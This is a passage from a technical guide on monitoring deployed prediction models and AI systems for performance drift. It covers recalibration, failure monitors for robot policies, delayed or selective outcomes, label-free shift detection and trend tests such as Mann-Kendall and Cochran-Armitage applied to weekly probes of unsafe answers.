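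An alert of this kind means that the monitor's probabilities no longer match the outcomes, which can also happen because failures have become rarer. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared seven types of model on admissions to US veterans' hospitals. All seven could still rank patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk as kidney injuries and deaths became less frequent. Similarly, EuroSCORE, a model of risk in heart surgery, became outdated because patients' outcomes improved so quickly, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. To find out whether a system is getting worse, the operator also has to check whether the monitor is overestimating or underestimating the risk of failure.

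### Updating with a guarantee

A triggered update can still make a model worse, as the refit to one quarter of transplant data did. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, set a limit on this damage. They judge a prediction by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed outcome. A predicted risk of 10% has a log loss of 2.30 if the patient has the disease and 0.11 if not.

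Feng and colleagues then define two kinds of regret. Type I regret is how much the updated model's average loss exceeds what the original model's would have been without any updates. Type II regret is how much it exceeds the average loss under the best sequence of corrections chosen in hindsight. A model that never changes has no Type I regret, but it may have a lot of Type II regret. Larger and more frequent updates tend to increase Type I regret and reduce Type II regret.

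The simpler method, Bayesian logistic regression (BLR), starts with a probability distribution over the intercept and slope, centred on the values fitted before deployment. After each outcome, Bayes' theorem shifts the distribution toward values that would have predicted that outcome better. A narrow starting distribution keeps the monitor close to its original version until many outcomes favour different values. BLR assumes that one correction is right for the whole period, so it gives old and new outcomes the same weight. A variant called MarBLR assumes that the right correction changes at each step with a small probability α, so it gives more weight to recent outcomes.

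Apart from constant factors, BLR's Type I regret over *T* cases is at most

(*d* / *T*) log(1 + *T* / *d*),

where *d* is the number of values that the method adjusts. With an intercept and a slope, this comes to 0.022 after 500 cases. With twelve adjustable values it is 0.090, so a more flexible correction has a weaker guarantee. MarBLR's bound has a further term, proportional to *d*α, that does not shrink as cases accumulate. The operator has to keep α small, or else accept that updating may cost something permanently.

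These bounds hold for any original model and any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. Like the quantile tracker's guarantee, they apply only to the average. In the simulations, miscalibration spiked under both methods near the start, when few outcomes had arrived. The bounds also don't cover subgroups. In one simulation, a minority group made up 20% of the population, and shifts occurred at different times in the two groups. Feng and colleagues measured miscalibration with an index that is ideally zero. A single MarBLR correction for everyone reduced the index from 0.612 to 0.176 in the majority, but only from 1.371 to 0.590 in the minority. A correction that used group membership gave a better result in the minority, 0.498, and a slightly worse one in the majority, 0.233.

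Feng and colleagues also replayed 108,002 admissions to University of California, San Francisco hospitals from 2012 to 2020. The model predicted whether patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, as happened in 2,756 admissions. They trained it on the first 2,500 admissions and calibrated it on the next 1,000. As the diagnosis became rarer, recalibration gradually lowered the predicted risks. The index of miscalibration, averaged over four periods, fell from 1.526 to 0.693 with BLR and 0.450 with MarBLR. AUROC rose only from 0.904 to 0.906 or 0.907.

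To improve the ranking as well, they added a second model and refitted it every 270 admissions to all the data so far. BLR or MarBLR learned how much weight to give it alongside the original. AUROC rose to about 0.925. The refitted model alone ranked nearly as well, but it was less well calibrated, with an index of 0.657 against 0.429 for the BLR combination, and it had no guarantee. Part of the gain in ranking may have come from having more data rather than from adapting to drift, since the original model had learned from only 92 patients with the disease.

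### Refitting the last layer of a failure monitor

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements, and they often fail. A failure monitor reads the model's activations while the robot works and computes a risk score each time the model plans its next movements. It raises an alarm if any score in the run exceeds a threshold. Developers normally train such a monitor before deployment and then freeze it, although the lighting, objects, cameras and the robot's model may change later.

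Every run provides one label, success or failure. The method, SFF for short, uses it to update only the monitor's last layer. The earlier layers convert the activations into a list of numbers *z*, and the score is a weighted sum of them, θ·*z*. With the elapsed time and a constant, the list has 130 entries. After each run, SFF chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ ρ^(age of run) × (average over the run's steps of (*y* − θ·*z*)²) + *a*‖θ − θ₀‖².

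Here *y* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and the sum covers all runs since deployment. Averaging over steps gives every run the same total weight, so failed runs don't count more just because they tend to last longer. The discount ρ reduces the influence of older runs. The last term pulls the weights toward θ₀, their values from offline training. With few outcomes this pull dominates, so the monitor starts out ranking runs as the frozen one does. The formula omits only a very small penalty that keeps the weights from growing. SFF finds the exact solution by solving 130 linear equations, without storing past runs. Scoring took about 2 milliseconds per planning step on one core of a small onboard computer.

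To test the ranking, Jadhav and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same task, using only scores from before the point when the task's shortest run ended. Simulated failures continue until the time limit, so without this cutoff a monitor could score well just by measuring elapsed time. On one set of tasks, elapsed time alone flagged every failure with 10% false alarms when there was no cutoff, but its AUROC was exactly 0.5 with the cutoff.

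SFF was developed on one set of simulated tasks, then tested on five others with its settings fixed. Each stream began with 200 runs under normal conditions. Conditions then changed without notice every 60 runs, for example to dimmer light, recoloured objects, a shifted camera or worn gripper fingers. The table shows AUROC from the 21st run after each change. One comparison method, detect-and-reset, retrained the monitor on recent runs whenever a statistical test detected a change in the inputs. The last row comes from 434 recorded runs of real robot arms and covers all runs after a switch to another task or another version of the robot's model.

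| Test | Frozen monitor | Detect-and-reset | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks (main test) | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| Other kinds of disturbance | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Development tasks, new starting positions | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Development tasks, different robot model | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |
| Real robots, four models pooled | 0.536 | 0.543 | 0.656 |

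SFF beat the frozen monitor on four of the five simulated tests and beat detect-and-reset on all five. The margins over the frozen monitor were small, between 0.02 and 0.05. In the main test, the gain of 0.030 was significant on the one-sided test that Jadhav and colleagues had fixed in advance, but the 95% interval just reached zero.

On the real robots the gain was 0.12, though even a score of 0.656 means the monitor ranked a failed run above a successful one only about two times in three. Both monitors scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch of task, but in runs 21 to 30 SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. The monitors were tested on recordings, so no alarm affected a robot. Each switch of task also replaced the robot's model. An operator would normally know about such a switch and could retrain the monitor then, an option that scored 0.613 in the tests.

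Detect-and-reset did worse than doing nothing in the simulations, partly because its alarm came a median of 17 runs late on the development tasks. The bigger problem was the reset itself. When Jadhav and colleagues returned SFF's last layer to its offline weights at the exact moment of each change, AUROC still fell by 0.02 to 0.09 in simulation and by 0.03 on the real robots. What SFF had learned under earlier conditions evidently remained useful in later ones. The discount results also suggest this, because development selected the slowest forgetting available, and removing the discount altogether changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

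So for this monitor, staleness was a smaller danger than having too few outcomes. The pull toward the offline weights helped most clearly where outcomes were scarcest. Removing it lowered AUROC by 0.033 on the real robots, where only a few dozen runs followed each switch. In simulation, a version without this pull that instead included the initial runs in its fit had a slightly higher AUROC than SFF on four of the five tests.

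Learning can also make a monitor less accurate when nothing changes. On the real robots, before any switch, SFF had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor. Wrong labels reduce accuracy further. In simulation, flipping a fifth of the outcomes lowered SFF's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.038.

A monitor that used no labels did better than SFF on the kitchen tasks, reaching 0.805, but it reached only 0.663 on the long tasks. It scored each run by how much the run's activations differed from those of earlier successful runs. The tests therefore support learning from outcomes more strongly than they support SFF's way of doing it.

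### Moving the threshold only after successes

Refitting changes the scale of the scores, so the threshold has to change too. SFF updates the threshold with the quantile tracker's rule, using a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05. It does this only after successful runs, so that the tracker's long-run guarantee covers the false-alarm rate. The guarantee holds even while the score is changing, and after 1,000 successes it keeps the rate within about 2 percentage points of the target.

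On the development tasks, Jadhav and colleagues compared this rule with one that updated the threshold after every run:

| Threshold moves after | False alarms among successful runs | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 8.2% | 94.1% |
| Every run | 0.5% | 29.4% |

The second rule holds the alarm rate over all runs at 10%. The table implies that about a third of the runs failed, so even a perfect monitor with that alarm rate could flag only about 30% of the failures, and 29.4% is close to that limit. Every correct alarm raised the threshold as if it had been a mistake, until hardly any successful runs reached it. The low false-alarm rate would have looked like good performance to an operator who didn't check how many failures the monitor missed.

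The 94.1% includes alarms that came late in a run. On the long tasks, SFF flagged 48% of failed runs before the time at which the quickest successful run ended, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor. Even those alarms may have come too late to prevent the failure.

*Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* reports a similar result for optical fibres that detect intruders along a perimeter. As simulated background noise rose, a fixed threshold produced 11.1% false alarms against a target of 5%. Recalibrating on recent events that someone had verified as harmless reduced this to 3.3%. The recalibrated system still caught only 58.5% of strong threats.

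In the five simulated tests, SFF's false-alarm rate was 8% to 9% overall and 10% to 12% in the first 20 runs after a change. The real recordings provide no comparable figure because Jadhav and colleagues had only five runs to set the first threshold and had to use a target of 50%.

The rule broke down when the light and the objects changed together, and false-alarm rates rose to between 19% and 37%. On the development tasks, 78% of these runs failed, so a block of 60 runs contained only about 13 successes and the threshold could move only 13 times. If the peak scores of successful runs rise by 0.2, the threshold needs about five false alarms to rise by the same amount, which is 38% of 13 successes. The frozen monitor used the same threshold rule and had false-alarm rates of 14% to 28% when both changed, so the shortage of successes probably explains much of the problem. The refitting may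 explain the rest, because weights fitted mostly to failed runs can also raise the scores of successful runs.

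## What if outcomes arrive late, only for some cases, or are changed by the alarm?

Recalibration works best when an outcome follows soon after each case and doesn't depend on what the monitor did. A robot's run meets both conditions if nobody steps in. But a bank may learn of a fraud weeks later, and reviewers often check only the cases that set off an alarm. A successful intervention also prevents the failure that would have confirmed the alarm.

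### Late outcomes

Suppose outcomes take 30 days to arrive and the operator recalibrates on a 60-day window of cases with known outcomes. These cases are 30 to 90 days old, with an average age of 60 days. If the failure rate jumps from 10% to 20%, the estimated failure rate stays at 10% for 30 days, reaches 15% after 60 days and 20% after 90. If the failure rate instead climbs by one percentage point a month, the estimate stays about two points too low.

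A 20-day window reduces the average age to 40 days but makes the estimate noisier. No window can reduce the average age below 30 days.

Failures and successes may also take different amounts of time to confirm. A customer can report a fraudulent payment the next day, but the bank can only call a payment genuine after long enough without a complaint. Suppose a bank handles 100 payments a day, 10% of them fraudulent, and the fraud reports are spread evenly over the 30 days after each payment. If the bank looks at the last 60 days and treats every unreported payment as genuine, it gets a fraud rate of 7.5%. If it leaves out unreported payments from the last 30 days, it gets 14.3%, because the only payments it still counts from those days are frauds. To get 10%, it has to leave out all payments from the last 30 days, including the known frauds.

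Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last months or years in medicine. Financial institutions also spend a long time checking new models before using them. Solozobov estimates that, with both delays, six months or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it.

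### Outcomes only for flagged cases

Patients who test negative for a disease rarely have the biopsy that would show whether the test was right. Statisticians call the resulting error "verification bias". *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes it as perhaps one of the earliest known cases of a prediction distorting its own evaluation.

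The made-up monitor from the first section, with its threshold at 66.5, flags 1,250 of 10,000 cases. Of these, 800 are failures and 450 are harmless. The 8,750 cases it doesn't flag include another 200 failures. An operator who reviews only flagged cases can work out that 64% of alarms are right, but the reviews would look the same whether the monitor missed no failures or 2,000.

Now suppose bad cases start to score around 55 instead of 75, so the monitor catches only 13% of them and reviewers confirm 130 failures instead of 800. Reviewers would see much the same if the monitor still worked and failures had dropped from 10% of cases to under 2%, so the operator may wrongly conclude that the AI system has improved.

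A random audit of unflagged cases can tell the two apart. If the operator reviews 2% of them, or 175 cases, each stands for 50, so each failure found counts as 50 failures. The estimated total is

failures among flagged cases + 50 × failures found in the audit.

On average the audit finds four of the 200 missed failures, which gives the right answer, 800 + 50 × 4 = 1,000. But a single audit may easily find two or six, and the estimate of missed failures is then 100 or 300. About one audit in 50 finds none at all. The typical error falls only with the square root of the number of reviews:

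| Share audited | Reviews | Missed failures found, on average | Typical error of the estimate of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 2 | 140 |
| 2% | 175 | 4 | 98 |
| 8% | 700 | 16 | 47 |
| 20% | 1,750 | 40 | 28 |

A 2% audit is therefore too small to tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 75%. But it can reveal the broken monitor, which misses about 870 failures, because it would find around 17 missed failures instead of four.

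The operator can get a somewhat more accurate estimate from the same 175 reviews by concentrating them where failures are likely. In this example, most missed failures score within ten points of the threshold. Reviewing 97 cases from that band and 78 from the rest, and counting each failure found as 21 or 86 respectively, reduces the typical error from 98 to about 76. If the failures move to lower scores, the estimate remains correct on average but becomes noisier, because each failure found there counts as 86.

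The same weights apply when the operator uses reviews to move the threshold. If reviewers see only flagged cases, a quantile tracker that updates after harmless cases can only raise the threshold. A 2% audit adds harmless cases that set off no alarm, but each one has to lower the threshold 50 times as far as it would if every case were reviewed. With the earlier step size of 0.05 and a target of 10%, one audited case would lower the threshold by 0.25, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the harmless scores. The operator would need a far smaller step size, which would make the threshold adapt more slowly.

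### Alarms that prevent failures

Suppose a monitor flags 100 cases, 60 of which would fail if nobody acted. The operator acts on all 100 and prevents 50 failures, so the records show only 10 failures. The alarms were right 60% of the time but appear to have been right 10% of the time.

If the monitor gave each of these cases a 60% probability of failure, an intercept fitted to the recorded outcomes would lower that to 10%. An alarm that goes off at a corrected probability of 30% would then need an original score of 85%, so similar cases would no longer set it off. Nobody would act on the next 100 such cases, and 60 would fail. Recalibrating on those failures would bring the threshold back down, and the cycle could start again even though neither the system nor its users had changed. A tracker that moves the threshold only after harmless cases has the same problem, because it would count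 90 false alarms here instead of 40.

An alarm can also cause the failure it predicts. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives the examples of a patient who receives palliative instead of curative care and dies, and a borrower who defaults because a high-risk rating led to a high interest rate. In such cases the records make the alarms look better than they were.

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test of whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Before a model goes into use, the operator assigns predictions to cases at random and compares how often the two groups fail. If *s* is the sum of the two failure rates and *d* the difference between them, the number of cases needed in each group is about

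3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²).

This calculation gives seven cases per group for detecting a fall from 60% to 10%, but nearly 1,900 for a fall from 12% to 10%. These numbers are too low for reliable detection because they put the expected result exactly at the limit of significance, where the test detects the fall only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many cases. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations, ten cases per group were enough for very large effects, while 10,000 were too few when the two rates were almost equal. The simple comparison also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike. If they help some people and harm others, the average effect may be zero.

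### Estimating what would have happened without action

Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper compares remedies using the example of a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days. When the predicted risk is high, doctors tend to schedule a follow-up appointment after five days, which may prevent the readmission. The useful measure of the model's precision is then counterfactual, namely the share of patients predicted to return without a follow-up who would actually return without one.

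One remedy is to choose partly at random, with known probabilities, which cases to act on. In the example of 100 flagged cases, the operator could withhold action from ten chosen at random. On average six of those ten fail, and counting each failure ten times gives the correct total of 60 failures without action, with a typical error of 15. About five of the six failures would have been prevented by action.

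Without randomisation, the operator has to estimate from past decisions how likely each patient was to receive a follow-up. This requires a period of observation before monitoring starts, and the records must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Some patients at every level of risk must also have gone without a follow-up, which becomes less likely as the model gets more accurate. If doctors skip the follow-up for only one high-risk patient in 100, that patient gets a weight of 100.

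A third method compares each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment the patient received, and tests whether the predictions were too extreme in any group. It doesn't need such weights, but the model must predict a risk for each treatment. Unless doctors choose treatments at random, the records must also include whatever influenced both their choices and the outcomes.

Feng and colleagues tested these methods in twelve simulated settings in which the risk of readmission suddenly rose. The unadjusted method was the fastest when risk rose for all patients, but only because the apparent precision had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest. The third method was consistently the most powerful of those that adjusted for treatment, and it worked about equally well with and without randomisation. Randomisation sped up detection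 by the weighted methods when the change affected the treatment doctors chose less often, and slowed it otherwise.

The third method reacts to miscalibration even in a small group of patients. If the model was never well calibrated for that group, the monitor may raise an alarm even though nothing has changed.

### Monitoring only the untreated cases

A simpler approach is to look only at untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can mislead and when it is still valid.

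Suppose 100 patients have a 60% risk of an outcome and 900 have a 5% risk. If doctors treat half of the high-risk patients, 7.9% of all untreated patients have the outcome. If doctors come to trust the model and treat nine in ten, the figure drops to 5.6%, although the patients and the model are the same. Within the high-risk group, however, 60% of untreated patients have the outcome in both situations. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor the calibration curve, which compares patients with the same predicted risk, instead of an overall rate. The comparison gets noisier as doctors treat more high-risk patients, because only ten untreated ones remain instead of 50.

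This approach provably works under either of two conditions. The first is that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This holds, for example, if doctors base the decision on the prediction alone. If they also use other recorded facts, such as age, the operator can compare patients who match on those too.

The second condition allows doctors to act on information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors can recognise the sickest patients on sight and treat them first, so that only 45% of the untreated patients in the 60% group have the outcome. If this figure rises to 55% and the gap is still 15 points, the group's true risk has risen to 70%. But the figure would also rise if doctors became worse at picking out the sickest patients, and the operator cannot distinguish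 these two causes from untreated patients alone.

### Correcting automatic labels with a few human ones

Sometimes a person could establish the outcome today, but only for a few cases. A language model can then label the rest, even though some of its labels will be wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human labels to correct for these mistakes. Their estimate of the error rate is

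*H* + *w* × (*A* − *A*′).

*H* is the error rate that people found in the cases they reviewed, *A*′ is the error rate from the automatic labels on those same cases, and *A* is the error rate from the automatic labels on a larger, unreviewed set. The weight *w* sets how much the automatic labels count.

Suppose an automatic judge finds errors in 12% of 1,500 answers. People find 20 errors in another 100 answers, and the judge finds 13 in the same 100. With *w* = 1, the estimated error rate is 20% + 12% − 13% = 19%. If both sets are random samples of the same traffic, the judge's two rates, *A* and *A*′, are equal on average, so even an inaccurate judge does not bias the estimate.

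A good judge makes the estimate more precise. If 11 of the 13 cases the judge flagged were errors that people also found, the typical error falls from 4.0 percentage points with human labels alone to 3.4. The best weight here is about 0.7, which reduces the typical error to 3.2 points, as precise as 157 human labels instead of 100. The best weight is the covariance between the human and automatic error indicators, divided by the variance of the automatic one and by 1 + *n*/*N*, where *n* and *N* are the numbers of reviewed and unreviewed cases. Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight only from earlier steps, because choosing it using the current labels could bias the result.

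The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the rate before deployment by more than a tolerance. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, which holds at all times simultaneously, so repeated checks don't add false alarms.

In the experiments, each step supplied one human label and 15 automatic ones, and the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm was 25%. A small model answered exam and common-sense questions, which became harder from step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and human labels alone at about step 530. The quality of the judge supplying the automatic labels mattered more, since with an adjustable weight, the average alarm time ranged from step 509 with the weakest judge to step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a test on images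 with increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and human labels alone at about step 800.

The automatic labels saved some human work, but the alarm was still late, partly because the test uses the average error rate since deployment. If a system makes errors in 10% of cases for 1,000 steps and in 20% afterwards, and the tolerance is five percentage points, the average takes another 1,000 steps to reach the limit. The longer a system has worked well, the longer the average stays within the tolerance after the system gets worse. Restarting the average at intervals would help, but each restart begins a new test with its own chance of a false alarm.

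Automatic labels can delay the alarm. With *w* = 1, a corrected value can lie between −1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, and this wider range loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only if the judge agrees with people often enough to make up for this. The method also needs some randomly chosen human labels at every step, which an audit of all traffic can provide but reviews of flagged cases alone cannot. If the true outcome takes 30 days to appear, the correction is also delayed by 30 days.

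### Monitoring without any outcomes

Some monitors use no outcomes after deployment. They use a substitute for the outcome instead of human labels, so they need an assumption about how that substitute behaves when conditions change.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the deployed model makes large errors. Using labelled data from before deployment, they choose a cutoff above which the second model marks a case as a likely large error, and measure the share of all cases it marks by mistake. Suppose that share is 2%. If the second model later marks 18% of cases, the monitor subtracts the 2% and estimates that at least 16% of cases now have large errors, less a margin for chance.

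The inference assumes that mistaken marks have not become more common. If new inputs merely look difficult and mistaken marks rise to 10% of cases, correct marks still make up only 8% of cases, as before, and the alarm is false. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, the assumption held only about half the time, although the violations were often smaller than one percentage point.

The monitor was tested on more than 7,000 shifts, simulated in four data sets by hiding part of the training data and bringing it back after deployment. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false, even though the second model predicted the size of errors poorly. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. On census data from different US states and years, where the shifts were real, the monitor's alarms were almost always right,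 but it detected only 48% of harmful shifts.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty as a substitute for outcomes, measured as one minus the probability of its most likely answer. The method monitors image classifiers that keep adjusting to new, unlabelled images. Each adjustment can change the scale of the uncertainty, so the method resets the cutoff every time, using 1,000 labelled images from before deployment.

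The weaker assumption here allows uncertain but correct answers to become more common, as long as enough confident errors offset them. If uncertain but correct answers rise from 2% to 5% of cases, at least 3% of cases must be confident errors. In a test with gradually increasing noise, this assumption held throughout, while Amoukou and colleagues' assumption failed for the ordinary error rate.

For four ways of adapting the classifier, the monitor detected severe noise within 25 steps and raised no alarm on unchanged images. It also detected a classifier that had adapted so badly that it gave every image the same label. But when a classifier did not adapt, the cutoff stayed fixed and the assumption failed throughout the severe-noise test, so the guarantee against false alarms no longer applied. When adaptation changed only the last layer, uncertainty varied too little between images, and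 the monitor missed severe shifts. Measuring the distance to the nearest typical example of a class worked better there. An operator would have trouble noticing either problem, because checking the assumption requires labels. In Zhang and colleagues' test on noisy images, where the classifier did not adapt, this label-free method raised no alarm.

The main open-source method in industry, confidence-based performance estimation, calculates the expected error rate from the model's predicted probabilities. Solozobov points out that this works only if the probabilities stay calibrated, and that the method tends to overestimate performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

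Every substitute of this kind is calculated from the inputs, so if the model and the distribution of its inputs stay the same, the distribution of the substitute does too, however much the outcomes change. Solozobov tested a combination of substitutes on about 590,000 card payments with artificial drift and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combination detected drift in every monitoring window when the inputs changed, but in none when only the relation between the inputs and fraud changed. Fraudsters can cause this second kind of drift on purpose by making their payments look like everyone else's.

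## How does a trend test over consecutive probes work?

An operator who cannot wait for outcomes from real use can probe the system regularly, grade its answers, and apply a trend test to the number of failures in each probe. If the prompts stay the same, a change in who uses the system cannot cause a rise in failures, but a change in grading can.

Suppose eight weekly probes of 200 prompts produce 4, 3, 5, 6, 5, 8, 7 and 9 unsafe answers. The operator has fixed the alarm threshold at 5%, or ten unsafe answers per probe. The highest count is nine, so no alarm goes off, although the rate has risen from 2% to 4.5%.

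### Comparing every pair of weeks

The Mann-Kendall test compares each week's count with the count from every later week, so eight weeks give 28 comparisons. For each one, it adds 1 to a total if the later count is higher, subtracts 1 if it is lower and adds nothing if the two are equal.

| Week | Unsafe answers | Later weeks with more | Later weeks with fewer | Later weeks with the same | Contribution to *S* |
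|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | – | – | – | – |
| Total | | 24 | 3 | 1 | 21 |

The total, *S*, is 21. A perfect rise would give 28. If nothing has changed and the probes are independent, every order of the eight counts is equally likely, and *S* averages zero. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from a US national laboratory, gives the variance for *n* probes as

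Var(*S*) = [*n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5) − Σ *t*(*t* − 1)(2*t* + 5)] / 18,

where the sum covers each group of equal counts and *t* is the size of the group. The only such group here is the pair of fives. The variance is therefore (8 × 7 × 21 − 2 × 1 × 9) / 18 = 64.3, and the standard deviation is 8.02. To use the normal distribution, the test first moves *S* one unit toward zero, which gives

*z* = (21 − 1) / 8.02 = 2.49.

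The chance of a value at least this high in an unchanged system, the one-sided p-value, is about 0.006.

The normal distribution is only an approximation for so few probes. Yue, Pilon and colleagues put its lower limit at eight values, but PNNL recommends a table of exact probabilities for ten or fewer. The operator can also count the possible orders directly. These eight counts can appear in 20,160 orders, of which 83 have an *S* of 21 or more, so the exact p-value is 0.004. With either p-value, the operator would conclude that the rise is probably real, even though the fixed line has not set off any alarm.

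### Using the counts themselves

The Mann-Kendall test uses only the order of the counts. If the week 8 probe had found 40 unsafe answers instead of nine, *S* would still be 21. It would also be 21 if each probe had used 2,000 prompts and found ten times as many unsafe answers, although the evidence would then be much stronger.

The Cochran-Armitage test uses the counts and the number of prompts. Its null hypothesis, as SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* defines it, is that the binomial proportion is the same at every level, here in every week. The test multiplies each week's count by its distance from the middle of the series, which is week 4.5, and adds the results:

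*T* = 4 × (−3.5) + 3 × (−2.5) + … + 7 × 2.5 + 9 × 3.5 = 31.5.

Late unsafe answers push *T* up and early ones pull it down. The overall rate is 47 out of 1,600, or 2.94%. With *m* prompts per probe and an overall rate *p*, the variance of *T* is

*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × Σ(week − 4.5)² = 200 × 0.0294 × 0.9706 × 42 ≈ 239.5.

Dividing 31.5 by the square root of 239.5 gives *z* = 2.04 and a one-sided p-value of 0.02. This is still evidence of a rise, but the p-value is more than three times that of the Mann-Kendall test.

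The difference comes from how the two tests allow for noise. The Cochran-Armitage test calculates the expected noise from the number of prompts and the rate. With 200 independent prompts and a rate of 2.94%, a weekly count has a standard deviation of 2.4. The counts in the example scatter around a straight line by only about 0.9, and a series this smooth would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. The Mann-Kendall test makes no assumption about the size of the noise, so it gives a small p-value when a series is smooth enough to put the counts in nearly perfect order.

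If the operator repeats the same 200 prompts, the smaller noise may be realistic. Suppose three of the prompts get an unsafe answer every week, and the other 197 together produce an average of 2.9 unsafe answers a week. The first three add nothing to the variation from week to week, so the standard deviation is 1.7 instead of 2.4. A Cochran-Armitage test that allowed for this would have a *z* of 2.9, so the ordinary version is too conservative when the prompts are fixed.

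The Cochran-Armitage test can also raise too many false alarms. If the 200 prompts consist of 20 groups of ten similar requests, the answers within a group may fail together. A correlation of only 0.1 within groups would nearly double the variance of the weekly count and raise the false-alarm rate of a test designed for 5% to about 12%. The Mann-Kendall test does not have this problem as long as different weeks are independent. It seems safer when the operator doesn't know how noisy the counts are, while the Cochran-Armitage test is better when each probe is a fresh random sample of prompts.

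### How fast the rate is rising

The Theil-Sen slope measures how large the rise is, which neither p-value does. It is the median of the slopes between every pair of weeks. From week 2 to week 6, for example, the count rises from 3 to 8, or by 1.25 a week. The middle two of the 28 slopes are 0.75 and 0.80, so the Theil-Sen slope is 0.775 unsafe answers a week, or 0.39 percentage points. If the rise continues, the rate will reach the 5% line around week 10.

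An ordinary least-squares line has nearly the same slope, 0.75, but the median is less affected by single odd values. If week 8 had 40 unsafe answers, the least-squares slope would rise to 3.33, while the Theil-Sen slope would rise only to 1.0.

Eight probes leave the slope rather uncertain. Sorting the 28 slopes and counting in from both ends gives an approximate 90% interval of 0.5 to 1.0 answers a week. An interval based on the sampling noise of 200 independent prompts would be much wider, from 0.1 to 1.4.

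### Several rises in a row

A simpler rule raises an alarm after *k* consecutive rises. A run of *k* rises involves *k* + 1 values. These values can appear in (*k* + 1)! orders, only one of which rises at every step. For independent values without ties, the chance of such a run is therefore 1/(*k* + 1)!, which is 1 in 6 for two rises, 1 in 24 for three and 1 in 120 for four.

These figures apply to one stretch of probes chosen in advance. In a series of eight probes, a run of three rises could start at any of five places, and an unchanged system has a 17% chance of producing at least one such run. The chance is 2.9% for a run of four rises.

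The example series never rises more than twice in a row, so a rule that requires three consecutive rises would miss the trend. The rule is generally weak because it compares only neighbouring weeks, where the noise is large compared with the trend. If the expected count rises by 0.75 a week and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.4, the next count is higher only 53% of the time, lower 36% of the time and the same 11% of the time. The count in week 8 is higher than the count in week 1 about 92% of the time. The Mann-Kendall test gets most of its power from such distant pairs, and a single drop does not reset it.

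### Changes that a trend test misses

A trend test measures whether counts are rising or falling, not how high they are. If 30% of answers have been unsafe since the first probe, the counts have no trend, and either test has only its usual small chance of raising an alarm. A rise followed by an equal fall also cancels out, so *S* is only 2 for the counts 2, 4, 6, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3.

A sudden jump followed by a plateau is harder to classify. Suppose the operator runs a Mann-Kendall test on the latest eight probes, with a one-sided significance level of 5%. Without ties, *S* must be at least 16 for the test to detect a trend, which happens by chance in 3% of tests. Lowering the threshold to 14, the next possible value, would raise that to 5.4%, just over the limit. Suppose also that the failure rate jumps so far that every count after the jump is higher than every count before it. The table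 shows the chance that a test in a given week detects the change.

| Probes since the jump | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 7 | 12% |
| 8 or more | 3% |

Even four weeks after a very large jump, the test misses it in two cases out of five, because the counts within each half of the series are in random order. After eight weeks, all the data come from after the jump, so the system appears stable at its new, worse level. The Cochran-Armitage test does much better at first, with a *z* above 8 in the first week if the weekly count jumps from 6 to 60. But it also finds nothing once all eight probes come from the new level. A fixed threshold at 5% would catch the jump immediately and keep raising alarms, so an operator has reason to use one alongside a trend test.

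An alarm from a trend test also doesn't show what kind of change took place. A steady rise and an accelerating one both give the maximum *S* if every count is higher than the one before.

### How small a slope the test can find

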